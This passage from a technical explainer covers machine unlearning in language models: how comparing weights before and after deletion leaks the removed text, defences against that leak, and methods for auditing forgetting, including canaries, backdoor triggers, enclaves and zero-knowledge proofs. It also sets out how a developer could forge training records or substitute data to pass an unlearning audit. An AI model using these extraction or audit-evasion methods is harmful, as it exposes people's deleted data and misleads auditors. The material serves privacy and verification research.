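| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On synthetic medical records, where the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, the rate rose from 14% with the old version to 21% with both. The old version alone was therefore already a serious leak, and the increase from using both ranged from a seventh to nearly threefold. These models had trained on the forgotten texts two or more times, shortly before the attack. A single article among billions of pages would probably be harder to extract.

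Approximate unlearning leaked less in this test. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the two versions together gave 7.3% after gradient ascent and 9.0% when the method also trained on retained text, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. For images, however, Hu and colleagues found that retraining leaked less. The two attacks use different evidence, since one uses the weights and the other compares predictions. Wu and colleagues attribute their result to the damage that approximate methods do, which makes the two models harder to compare. If so, a method that did less damage would leak more, because the forgotten text would account for more of the difference between the models.

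Related work on language models studies what fine-tuning added. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output scores before and after fine-tuning to find the words that matter most to the change. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning to look for text that would train the model about as well as the original data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the fine-tuning data came from each subject area. These methods might apply with little change to an update made by negation, because such an update is a reversed fine-tuning vector.

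### Would an adapter, Fisher values or a cached gradient reveal less?

The attacks above compared complete models, so they don't measure how much a smaller format would hide. How each format works gives some indication.

Publishing the update as an adapter probably does little to hide what was removed. Running the model with and without the adapter gives the two versions that Wu and colleagues' attack compares. The adapter's low rank isn't much protection either. In a linear layer, each token adds a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, so the gradient for a 16-token sentence has a rank of at most 16, and a rank-16 adapter can represent all of it.

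The Fisher values that FIUn shares are gradients squared and then averaged over the forgotten examples. If there is only one such example, they reveal the size of every gradient entry and hide only its sign. Averaging over many examples hides more, but high values in a language model's last layer could still make the rows for the person's surname stand out. Publishing a second set of values, computed on the retain set to protect general knowledge, would also give attackers a rough estimate of the curvature that Bertran and colleagues had to compute from public data.

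Newatia and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that individual examples are hard to recover from RELOAD's cache, which sums the gradients of the whole training set. Existing reconstruction methods require the batch size or assume that no two examples share a label, and most of the images they recover are unrecognisable. But the cache is designed to let anyone who has the retain set compute the forget gradient. It is reasonably safe if only the provider holds it, and much less safe if published alongside a model trained on public web pages. Publishing g and H directly, so that the clinic could compute its own update, would give g to an attacker, who would not have to estimate it.

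### Batching requests

A provider can process several deletion requests together, so that Δ mixes their effects. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten of 5,000 records at once, the AUC of their attack on one classifier fell from 0.972 to 0.842. When Hu and colleagues unlearned 128 photos together, most became harder to recover, but a few remained recognisable.

For text, batching may not help much. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the forget set made little difference to extraction, probably because models memorise each passage separately. Waiting also keeps the article in the base for longer, while people keep building descendants that will need correcting.

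### Adding noise

Differential privacy is the standard formal guarantee. A randomised training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.7, including a record can at most roughly double the probability of any result, apart from δ. At ε = 4.64 the factor is about 100. Chen and colleagues trained both versions of a logistic regression this way. The AUC fell from about 0.97 to about 0.52 at ε = 4.64 and 0.50 at ε = 0.7, with some loss of accuracy that they don't quantify. This protection has to be in place when the original model is trained, so it comes too late for the January base.

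It is hard to hide what was removed by adding noise only to Δ. To hide whether Δ contains a particular change, the noise in that direction must be about as large as the change. Ordinary noise is equally strong in every direction, so the noise on each weight would be about as large as the whole change. In a model with a billion weights, that is about 30,000 times the typical change to a weight from unlearning, which would ruin the model. Far less noise can blur a reconstruction of the removed text, but someone who already suspects a particular text could still test whether Δ points in the direction that unlearning it would produce.

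The experiments show the same trade-off. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the recovered photos became blurred only once the noise had reduced accuracy to 93% of its undefended level. Wu and colleagues added noise during retraining. When there was enough noise to reduce extraction to roughly what the old version alone allowed, the model had lost nearly everything it had learned from the retained texts.

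Targeted changes reduce accuracy less but carry no such guarantee. *UnlearnShield* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the direction of Δ while keeping the model's outputs on the forgotten image nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the similarity between recovered and original images from 0.75 to 0.29 (1 means identical), while accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.2%. Plain noise in the same test reduced accuracy to 10%, or chance level. The method still worked against an attacker who knew about it, but the tests cover only image models that forget one photo at a time.

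In *WARP* (unrelated to the method of the same name above), Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that moves the unlearned model to different weights that produce the same outputs, so that the difference from the original no longer consists mainly of the forget gradient. They tested it on six unlearning methods, against an attacker with both models' weights and full knowledge of the method. The AUC for membership ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 without the defence and from 0.53 to 0.91 with it. The defence helped in every case, but some models still leaked badly.

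Both defences could spoil a transferred update, because a disguise that is harmless on the base can change what a descendant does. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The base has weights 2 and 3, so it multiplies by 6. Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 4 and 1.5, which still multiplies by 6. The published difference is +2 and −1.5. A descendant with weights 3 and 3 multiplies by 9, but adding the difference gives it weights 5 and 1.5, so it multiplies by 7.5. Another version of Maheri and colleagues' defence uses only directions that retained data doesn't activate, which would protect the clinic's letters only if they don't activate those directions either.

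### Keeping the update on the provider's machines

A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can add Δ itself and never release the weights. This prevents attacks that require the weights, but customers can still compare the model's answers from before and after the correction. The company can make this comparison less revealing by returning only the final answer, without probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' tests on classifiers, withholding probabilities brought the attack's AUC close to 0.5, although they warn that an attacker may be able to estimate the missing probabilities through repeated queries. Probabilities can't be withheld if the weights are open, because anyone running the model can see them.

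Keeping the update secret limits which fine-tuned models can receive it. The provider can't correct the clinic's model and send it back, because the clinic could subtract its old weights and recover Δ. The clinic would instead have to upload its model and use it only on the provider's machines, which would mean sending patient details there whenever it drafted a letter.

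## How can a holder check the forgetting without seeing the data?

After adding Δ, the clinic can test its letters but not its forgetting, because it doesn't have the article and the provider shouldn't send it. The provider can write questions about the article but doesn't have the clinic's weights, which may have memorised patient details. Someone who says that the correction worked could mean any of three things:

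- the clinic added the prescribed update to its model;
- the corrected model no longer reveals the article;
- the corrected model behaves as if the base had never trained on the article.

The clinic can check that it added Δ correctly by subtracting its old weights from the new ones and comparing the result with the published Δ. It needs a proof only to convince someone else. But a proof of the addition wouldn't show that the model has forgotten. In the earlier two-weight example, the descendant at (−0.5, 0) had a forget loss of 0.5 both before and after the update. Its holder could prove that they had added Δ correctly, even though the model still fit the material as well as before. Each descendant therefore needs its own test of forgetting, while one test is enough for the base because everyone who adds Δ to θ0 gets the same model.

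A model that reveals nothing may also differ from a retrained reference, for example if it produces gibberish whenever someone mentions the person. The main ways of checking establish different things:

| Method | Provider sends | Clinic sends | What a good result shows | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface | Questions about the person | Answers | These questions don't draw out the article | The clinic uses the same model for its letters and keeps the questions private |
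| Canaries | Questions about invented facts | Answers, or nothing if it tests itself | The model has lost the invented facts | The article is no harder to forget |
| Trusted hardware | Encrypted questions | Encrypted weights | These questions don't draw out the article | The hardware maker and the cloud company |
| Proof of the update | The prescribed change | Fingerprints of its weights and a proof | The clinic applied the change | The change causes forgetting in this model |
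| Proof of a test result | Test texts | A fingerprint of its weights and a proof | The model's loss on those texts | The clinic keeps the texts private |

### Asking the model questions

In the simplest test, the clinic puts its model behind an interface and the provider queries it. *TRUCE* (2024) classifies such arrangements by which party the others have to trust. Here the provider has to trust the clinic, which sees every query and could answer with a different model from the one that writes its letters. If the clinic instead sends its weights to the provider, it has to trust the provider with any patient details they contain.

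Mixing the real questions with decoys about other people would do little to hide which ones are real, because the clinic can run every question on both the January and July files and see where the answers differ.

If the interface returns probabilities, the provider can also measure how much less likely an answer has become. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, use this score:

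G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(before) − log p(after)]

Suppose an answer has two tokens, whose probabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and from 0.8 to 0.2. Their log-probabilities fall by 2.30 and 1.39, so G, the average, is about 1.84. Tiwary and colleagues compare the original model with the unlearned one, and count a deletion as auditable if G clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. The clinic would instead compare its own model with and without Δ.

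They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, and none did well on all four criteria: forgetting, retention, resistance to membership attacks and auditability. Gradient ascent was among the methods that failed on auditability. Their remedy is to train the unlearned model further until G on the forget set reaches about 6, which makes each token roughly 400 times less likely on average. The audit result is then clear, but it is weaker evidence because the provider has trained the model on the test itself. A second stage drafts replies with the original model and rejects those with a high G, so the weights that contain the article stay in use.

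Testing a model's answers can also miss knowledge that remains inside it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares internal representations before and after unlearning and finds that significant knowledge persists in models that pass standard tests. This kind of audit requires having the weights and the forget set in the same place.

### Canaries

A canary is a harmless invented fact, like the ones HERD tracks, that the provider plants in the training data to test for later. If the provider had planted 20 canaries in the January base and removed them with the same update that removed the article, it could publish the questions and answers about the canaries. The clinic could then test its own model without learning anything about the person.

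Suppose the corrected model recalls none of the 20. If its true recall rate for such facts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So a model that recalls none of the 20 canaries may still recall about one such fact in seven. If it recalls one of the 20, the bound rises to about 22%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 canaries with none recalled, and below 1% takes 299.

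The clinic should first ask its uncorrected model the same questions, because only canaries that the model recalled before the update can show the update's effect. If fine-tuning had already erased eight of the 20, the bound would be about 22% even if the updated model recalled none of the other 12.

The bound covers only facts that resemble the canaries, and the article may be harder to forget. A canary might appear in a few documents, in wording the provider knows exactly, about a name that occurs nowhere else. Details of a real person's life may appear on many websites in many wordings, alongside people and places the model knows from other sources. An update could remove the canary completely and still leave some ways to extract the real facts. This is an inference, not a measured result. A provider could test it by planting some canaries once and others hundreds of times, with paraphrases,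 and comparing how many of each kind survive the update.

It is too late to do this for the January base. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises most verification methods for requiring someone to alter samples before training and for covering only a small preset group of samples. The clinic can't make up for the missed step by fine-tuning canaries into its own model now, because the canaries would be part of τ, while the article is part of θ0.

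A holder who knows the canaries could also train the model to forget only those. That doesn't matter if the clinic is testing for its own benefit, but a provider who wants evidence from the clinic has to keep some canaries secret until the test.

### Backdoor tests

The people who supply the data can also mark it themselves. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), each participating user plants a backdoor like the one in the federated experiments by adding a secret trigger to some of their samples and giving those samples a false label. After requesting deletion, the user submits new samples with the trigger and counts how often the model returns the false label.

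If the trigger works 80% of the time in a model that kept the data and 10% of the time in one that never had it, 30 queries should produce about 24 false labels from the first model and about 3 from the second. Sommer and colleagues found that when 5% of users marked half of their data, 30 queries kept the rates of false accusations and missed violations each below 1 in 1,000. The test still worked when the server used a method for finding and removing backdoors.

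A user could run this test on the clinic's model too, because the test needs only the model's predictions. But the person in the article probably didn't write the article, so they couldn't have marked it. The clinic's fine-tuning might also have weakened the trigger without removing anything else, which would look like a successful deletion. Few developers would want to release a language model containing other people's secret triggers.

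### Hiding both the questions and the weights

An enclave is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it, and it signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. This allows two parties who don't trust each other to run a test together. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished safety prompts. For the clinic and the provider, the procedure would be:

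1. One of them starts an enclave with software that both have approved.
2. Each checks the signed fingerprint to confirm that this software is running.
3. The clinic uploads its weights and the provider uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the score and shuts down.

The enclave hides the questions from the clinic and the weights from the provider, but both have to trust that the hardware maker and the cloud company won't collude against them. In the pilot, the evaluators also had to trust Google, because Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report and the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. Open-source software can run most models with public weights, so the clinic and the provider might not have to rely on code they can't inspect.

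In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a graphics processor. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 for an unquantized version on an ordinary graphics processor. At the enclave's speed, a test with 400 questions and 100-token answers would take about six hours and cost about $2.30. Enclaves on newer graphics processors are much faster, and Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%.

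The enclave designed by Schnabl and colleagues can also quantize a model and publish a signed record linking the fingerprints of the original and the quantized copy. An enclave could add Δ in the same way, proving the addition without revealing the clinic's weights. When the clinic later runs the model inside an enclave, each answer can come with a record linking it to the audited weights, so the clinic can't pass the test with one model and write its letters with another.

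Hidden questions are still only a sample. If the provider can write just 20 questions about the article, even a perfect score gives a bound of 14% at best, as with the canaries. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because questions about one person aren't independent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing their private inputs. The clinic would first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes its weights without disclosing them. It would then prove a statement about the weights behind that fingerprint. Three systems show what such statements can cover and how large the models can be:

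| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training on a given dataset | Network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 minutes |
| ZK-APEX | A prescribed forgetting step | Image model with about 86 million weights | About 2 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss on chosen texts | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

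*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol in which the server commits to its model, its training data and a list of deleted records. The server proves that it trained and unlearned as agreed, and that the deleted record is on the list and no longer in the training data. Later proofs would fail if the server put the same record back, but not if it added a copy under a new identifier. Proving the deletion of ten records from a linear regression took between 53 seconds and 5 minutes, depending on the unlearning method. This approach is far from being able to prove how a provider trained a large language model.

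Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, come closest to the clinic's situation. A provider wants to know whether clients have corrected models that they fine-tuned privately. It scores each weight of the base by how much the forget loss should rise if that weight became zero:

score = −gθ + ½hθ²

where θ is the weight, g is the gradient of the forget loss and h is its curvature. The provider publishes a list of the highest-scoring weights, called a mask. Each client sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others to protect its own task, using curvature measured on its own data.

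Suppose the mask changes one weight from 0.5 to zero, and the curvature of the client's loss is 2 for each of two weights and 1 between them. Removing that weight alone raises the client's loss by 0.25. If the client also raises the other weight by 0.25, the loss increases by only about 0.19. The client proves that the masked weights are zero and that its adjustment is the best one under this formula.

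Maheri and colleagues tested the method on an image model after full fine-tuning on sketches. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Images to forget (%) | Client's own task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5 | 81.0 |
| Mask only | 50.2 | 74.3 |
| Mask and adjustment | 50.2 | 80.9 |
| Retrained and fine-tuned again | 50.1 | 81.0 |

This is also encouraging for transfer, because the provider computed the mask on the base and it worked on a fine-tuned descendant. It doesn't test adding Δ, though, because setting a weight to zero removes whatever fine-tuning added there, so the change differs between clients. In a smaller test on a language model with 125 million weights, accuracy on the code to be forgotten fell from 65.3% to 61.8%, close to the reference's 61.5%. The original and the reference differ by less than four points, so that test provides little evidence of how well the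 method removes something the model knows thoroughly.

The proof covers only the procedure. Maheri and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee forgetting, which they measure separately. They also assume that the client has already committed to the right model. Since the mask comes from the base model, its scores become less accurate as fine-tuning moves the weights further from the base model's, just as Δ can become less effective.

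A proof about behaviour would be more useful. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the holder commit to its weights before the auditor reveals any test texts, so the holder can't adapt the model to them. The holder then proves the model's loss on those texts, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. But the holder sees the texts, so this method can't keep the article private.

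The proof would work well with secret canaries. The provider could reveal them only after the clinic had committed to its weights, which would stop the clinic from removing just those facts. Nobody appears to have tried this combination. The proof uses a version of the model whose weights are rounded to integers, and coarse rounding can undo unlearning. The clinic would therefore have to check that the rounded and original models behave alike.

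### Comparing with a retrained reference

Neither a proof of the update nor a low recall score shows that the clinic's model matches one whose base never saw the article. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test for such a match by repeating both training and unlearning. In each run, they train a model with a random half of some candidate batches of data, make it unlearn that half, and guess from the resulting model which of the candidate batches it had trained on. If unlearning were perfect, their guesses would be right about half the time.

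Guessing better than chance whether a result came from unlearning or retraining gives a lower bound on ε, a quantity from differential privacy. Here, ε limits how much the unlearned model's distribution can differ from that of a retrained reference. For methods without formal guarantees, including gradient ascent, the lower bounds often exceeded 50. An ε of 50 would allow a result to be more than 10²¹ times as likely from unlearning as from retraining. For two methods with formal guarantees, the bounds were very small, so the test did not refute those guarantees.

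The test can refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm one, because a better guessing method might succeed where this one failed. It also takes many training runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images and a collection of Shakespeare's text. A provider could use such results to choose an unlearning method, but the clinic couldn't run the test on its own model.

### Can anyone prove that a model has forgotten?

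*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can establish unlearning from the weights alone, because training with or without the deleted data can produce the same weights. For example, if a training step averages a gradient of 3 from the article and 1 from another page, two other pages with gradients of 2 each would give the same step. A dishonest developer could therefore keep the model unchanged and forge a training record that leaves out the article. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only a developer's claim to have run a particular algorithm.

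Even a record of the algorithm can mislead an auditor. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who retrains without the deleted records but replaces each one with the most similar retained example of the same class. An auditor who replays the training finds no errors, and the model also passes backdoor tests. The model can still keep some of what the deleted records taught it, even though it was trained only on retained data, because the developer used the deleted records to choose the replacements.

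*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example is vanishingly unlikely to closely reproduce a given training step unless someone engineers the data. This suggests that forged records of the kind Thudi and colleagues describe are hard to make, because they need nearly identical steps. The result is less effective against the attack by Zhang and colleagues, whose record comes from a real training run and needs only roughly similar examples. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs with specific defences against forging, and ZK-APEX avoids the problem by using no random batches.

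Adding Δ involves no random batches either, so the clinic can't fake the addition this way. The clinic can confirm that it added the published numbers, but not that the provider computed them from the article or that the July file has forgotten the article.

A clinic that passes every test might still have its old model on a backup disk. Maheri and colleagues do not guarantee that old copies are deleted, and propose instead that every later prediction must come from the certified model. Even a good test result may not satisfy a legal request. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that existing techniques give only probabilistic guarantees, while the law treats data as either deleted or not.

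## What would the holder of a fine-tuned descendant have to do?

Suppose the clinic missed the provider's announcement in July. That month it averaged its letter-writing model with a downloaded model that summarises medical notes, and compressed the result to 4 bits to run on its office computers. Both parents have 8 billion weights and come from the same base family. In August the clinic learns about Δ. These are the steps it would have to take:

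| Step | What the clinic does | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the base | Finds the exact revision in its training records | Compares its weights with those of known bases |
| 2. Find the full-precision weights | Retrieves the 16 GB model from which it made the 4-bit files | Runs Δ as a separate adapter beside the 4-bit weights |
| 3. Compare shapes and vocabulary | Checks that every matrix in Δ has a counterpart of the same size | Corrects only the matching parts, or corrects the outputs |
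| 4. Look for an earlier correction | Finds out which base each parent came from | Estimates from the weights how much of Δ is already there |
| 5. Add the update | Adds the missing part of αΔ to a copy | Redoes the fine-tuning on the corrected base |
| 6. Choose α | Compares several values | Uses the provider's value |
| 7. Test its own task | Scores drafts of letters it kept out of training | Asks staff to rate new drafts |
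| 8. Check the forgetting | Uses the provider's test or canaries | Records the forgetting as unconfirmed |
| 9. Rebuild the 4-bit files | Quantizes the corrected model and repeats both tests | Uses 8 bits, or keeps Δ as an adapter |
| 10. Replace the old copies | Deletes them from every computer and backup | Stops its software from loading the old files |

### Finding the right base and adding the update

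A model's name may not identify the exact version of its base. Hugging Face stores every change to a model's files as a commit with its own identifier, and developers can tag important versions (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, 2024). Many developers don't state the version explicitly, which *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) calls a significant oversight.

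The exact revision matters most if the provider publishes only the corrected model and the clinic has to calculate Δ itself. If the clinic subtracts the wrong revision of the old base, it gets Δ plus the difference between the two revisions, and will add both to its model.

If the records are missing, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may identify the base. A method by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, also gives an idea of how many generations separate two models. It builds a third model with the weights

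θ(parent's starting weights) + θ(parent) − θ(child)

and compares how all three respond to the same inputs. In families of small image classifiers, similarity scores clustered at 0.83–0.88 for parent and child, 0.54–0.57 for grandparent and grandchild, and 0.39–0.45 one generation further apart. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. However, the provider would have to supply the parent's weights from before its training, and someone would have to train the comparison on pairs with a known relationship.

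In step 4, the clinic finds that the summarising model came from the July file, so its merged model already contains ½Δ. To reach a total of αΔ, the clinic must add (α − ½)Δ. When α = 1, this is half the update.

Rounding can erase the update when it is added to the weights. Many language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Ordinary unlearning may change a weight by only 0.00003, and rounding the sum to bfloat16 would restore the old value. The clinic should add the update in 32-bit numbers and quantize directly from the result.

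### Choosing α without the forget set

The strength α has to be high enough to remove the article and low enough to preserve the letters, but the clinic can measure only the letters. These invented figures show the problem:

| α | Drafts that staff accept (%) | Questions about the article answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 70 |
| 1 | 92 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 5 |

The clinic sees only the middle column, where doing nothing or adding half the update looks best. The clinic can test the letters to find out whether α is too high, but not whether it is too low.

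The right strength also depends on how much a model still retains. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made models forget five groups of TOFU authors in turn. By the time they reached a later group, the earlier rounds had already weakened the model's memory of it, so they argue that unlearning it at the same strength does unnecessary damage. A descendant whose fine-tuning has weakened its memory of the article may likewise need a smaller α.

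Their method, ALKN, subtracts a fine-tuning vector but trains it less hard on words that the model has partly forgotten. It weights each word's loss by

1 / (1 + e^(s(1 − p)))

where p is the probability the model gave the word before this training and s is a constant. With s = 4, a word with p = 1 has a weight of 0.5, and one with p = 0.25 has a weight of about 0.05. The calculation needs the forget set, so the provider could use it on the base but the clinic couldn't use it on its own model.

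The simplest solution is for the provider to recommend a value of α. The provider could test the update on 20 public descendants, choose a value that works on most of them and describe the failures. The clinic would then not have to measure or share anything, but the recommended value could still be wrong for its model.

A test run by the provider would be much more informative. The clinic could prepare five versions with different values of α for the provider to test in an enclave. With 400 questions for each version, this would take about 30 hours and cost about $12 at the speed and price that Schnabl and colleagues measured. The clinic could then take the smallest α that passes and check its letters at that strength.

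If the provider planted canaries in the base model, the clinic could search for α on its own. It should choose α with one group of canaries and confirm the choice with another. If it tries many values and reports the one that makes a group disappear, using only that group, the unlearning will look more effective than it is.

Sometimes no value of α will both pass the forgetting test and leave the letters good enough. In that case, the clinic should redo its fine-tuning or stop using the model. Lowering α to keep the letters good is unsafe, because a partial update can strengthen the memory it was meant to remove. If the clinic can't get a forgetting test, it should use the provider's value of α and not reduce it.

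The clinic's model could still write good letters but be damaged in other ways. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights at a level of 2%, its score on a broad collection of text fell from 0.764 to 0.732, while its scores on TOFU and Harry Potter texts barely changed. The clinic should therefore also ask its model some general questions, including medical ones unrelated to its usual letters.

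### When deletion requests keep coming

With monthly updates, the clinic's model would soon accumulate many changes. Near a minimum of the loss, damage grows with the square of the change, so twelve equal updates in the same direction do 144 times the damage of one, compared with 12 times if they don't interact. *SoK* estimates that even a 3% loss of utility per request would reach about 45% after 20 requests.

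Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested repeated subtraction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They first fine-tuned it on ten books, then removed one book at a time. Their own method, SSU, changes only the weights with the largest gradients and adds mismatched passages to the training before subtracting. The table shows MMLU scores, starting from 66.2%:

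| Books removed | Plain subtraction (%) | SSU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| 8 | 35.2 | 62.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 60.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 60.2 |

Plain subtraction destroyed the model when the researchers removed the ninth book. The experiment is less informative about forgetting, because the original model hardly reproduced the books. Its continuations of the first book had a word-overlap score of 0.27, compared with 0.23 for books outside the forget set. Some removed books also became easier to reproduce as the researchers removed others.

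*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to stop new updates from disturbing earlier ones. For each layer, the method stores the main directions of the activations that earlier forget sets produced, then removes those directions from each new gradient. If an earlier request produced activations along (1, 0), a new gradient of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and the layer's response to the earlier activations stays the same. The provider doesn't have to keep the old forget sets.

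After five TOFU requests, this raised the utility of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.159 to 0.461 with gradient ascent and from 0.496 to 0.532 with NPO. The original model scored 0.599. As with the null-space adapter, the protection could be weaker on the clinic's model because its activations differ from the base's. Belieni and colleagues also tested only five requests, on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

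Much longer sequences of unlearning requests are possible on a base model. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) processed 300 requests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their method skips redundant text, chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning algorithm for each request and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. The model's final MMLU score was 65.6%, compared with 66.0% for the retrained reference, while gradient ascent reduced it to chance level. Despite the similar MMLU scores, the model matched the reference only partly, scoring 0.73 on forgotten material and 0.71 on retained material, where 1 is a perfect match.

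Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. In the ALKN paper's test on Phi-1.5, utility fell only from 0.524 to 0.453 over five unlearning requests. When Belieni and colleagues tested ALKN on the smaller Llama model, utility fell from 0.599 to 0.004. Xu and colleagues found that a model updated with ALKN still scored 62.2% on MMLU after 300 requests. The provider would therefore have to test its chosen method on its own base model and on some descendants.

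Preserving knowledge can also weaken the forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four requests to forget news articles. An existing method lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, while a modified version lost 3.0%. However, the modified version's forgetting score fell from 0.839 after the first request to 0.604 after the fourth.

In all of these experiments, the researchers computed each update on the model that had received the earlier ones. None tests a series of updates on a descendant. The safest arrangement for the clinic would be for the provider to publish one cumulative update each time, equal to the latest corrected base minus the January base. The provider could then test the combined effect on the base. The clinic would replace the old update with the new one:

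θ(new) = θ(old) − α(old)Δ(old) + α(new)Δ(new)

Here α(old) is the total strength already in the model, including any part inherited through a merge. With this method, the clinic doesn't need to keep an uncorrected copy, but it must record which update it used and at what strength. It also has to repeat the tests, because the new total strength may interact differently with the model's fine-tuning. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that providers will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. If updates came quarterly instead of monthly, the clinic would run eight fewer sets of tests a year, but people would wait longer for their data to be removed.

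After any new fine-tuning, the clinic has to retest the unlearning, whether it trained the corrected model directly or subtracted the update before fine-tuning and added it back afterwards.

### The cost of redoing the fine-tuning

Adding Δ to 8 billion weights should take minutes on an ordinary computer with enough memory. Redoing the clinic's fine-tuning may also be cheap. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. For 10,000 letters of 500 tokens, used three times each, that comes to

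6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations

A data-centre processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would take about half an hour to repeat the fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning would probably need the memory of several processors. A clinic that still has its letters and training code therefore saves little computing time by transferring the update. Either way, it has to test the letters the model writes, check that the model has forgotten the unlearned material, rebuild the 4-bit files and replace the old copies.

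Redoing the fine-tuning also avoids having to choose α, although the new training might restore the model's knowledge of the article. Transfer becomes more attractive when the original training was long or the data is no longer available. In this case, the clinic would need to retrain only its own parent model and merge again, because the summarising model already came from the July file. If both parents had come from the January base, the clinic would also need the other developer's data or cooperation.

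### Do holders maintain their models?

Activity on Hugging Face suggests that few holders would follow this procedure regularly. In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes but the average was 52.6 days, which suggests short bursts of work separated by long gaps. Even a long list of commits may not mean regular maintenance, because some developers' software uploads the model automatically at every training step. An earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that weight changes become less common relative to documentation and configuration changes later in a model's life.

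People who build software on public models don't replace them often either. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 open-source projects and found a change of model in only 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about a third of the rate for ordinary software libraries. Projects tended to add models and keep the old ones, so an old descendant could stay in use even after its developer publishes a corrected version.

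Developers who use a commercial model have to switch when its provider withdraws it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined how open-source applications responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. Developers made an estimated 82% of the switches after the shutdown date, when the applications had already started to fail. The median switch added 6 lines of code for applications that only sent prompts, but nearly 700 for those with fine-tuned models. The clinic's old model will keep writing letters even if nobody corrects it, so no failure will prompt the clinic to act.
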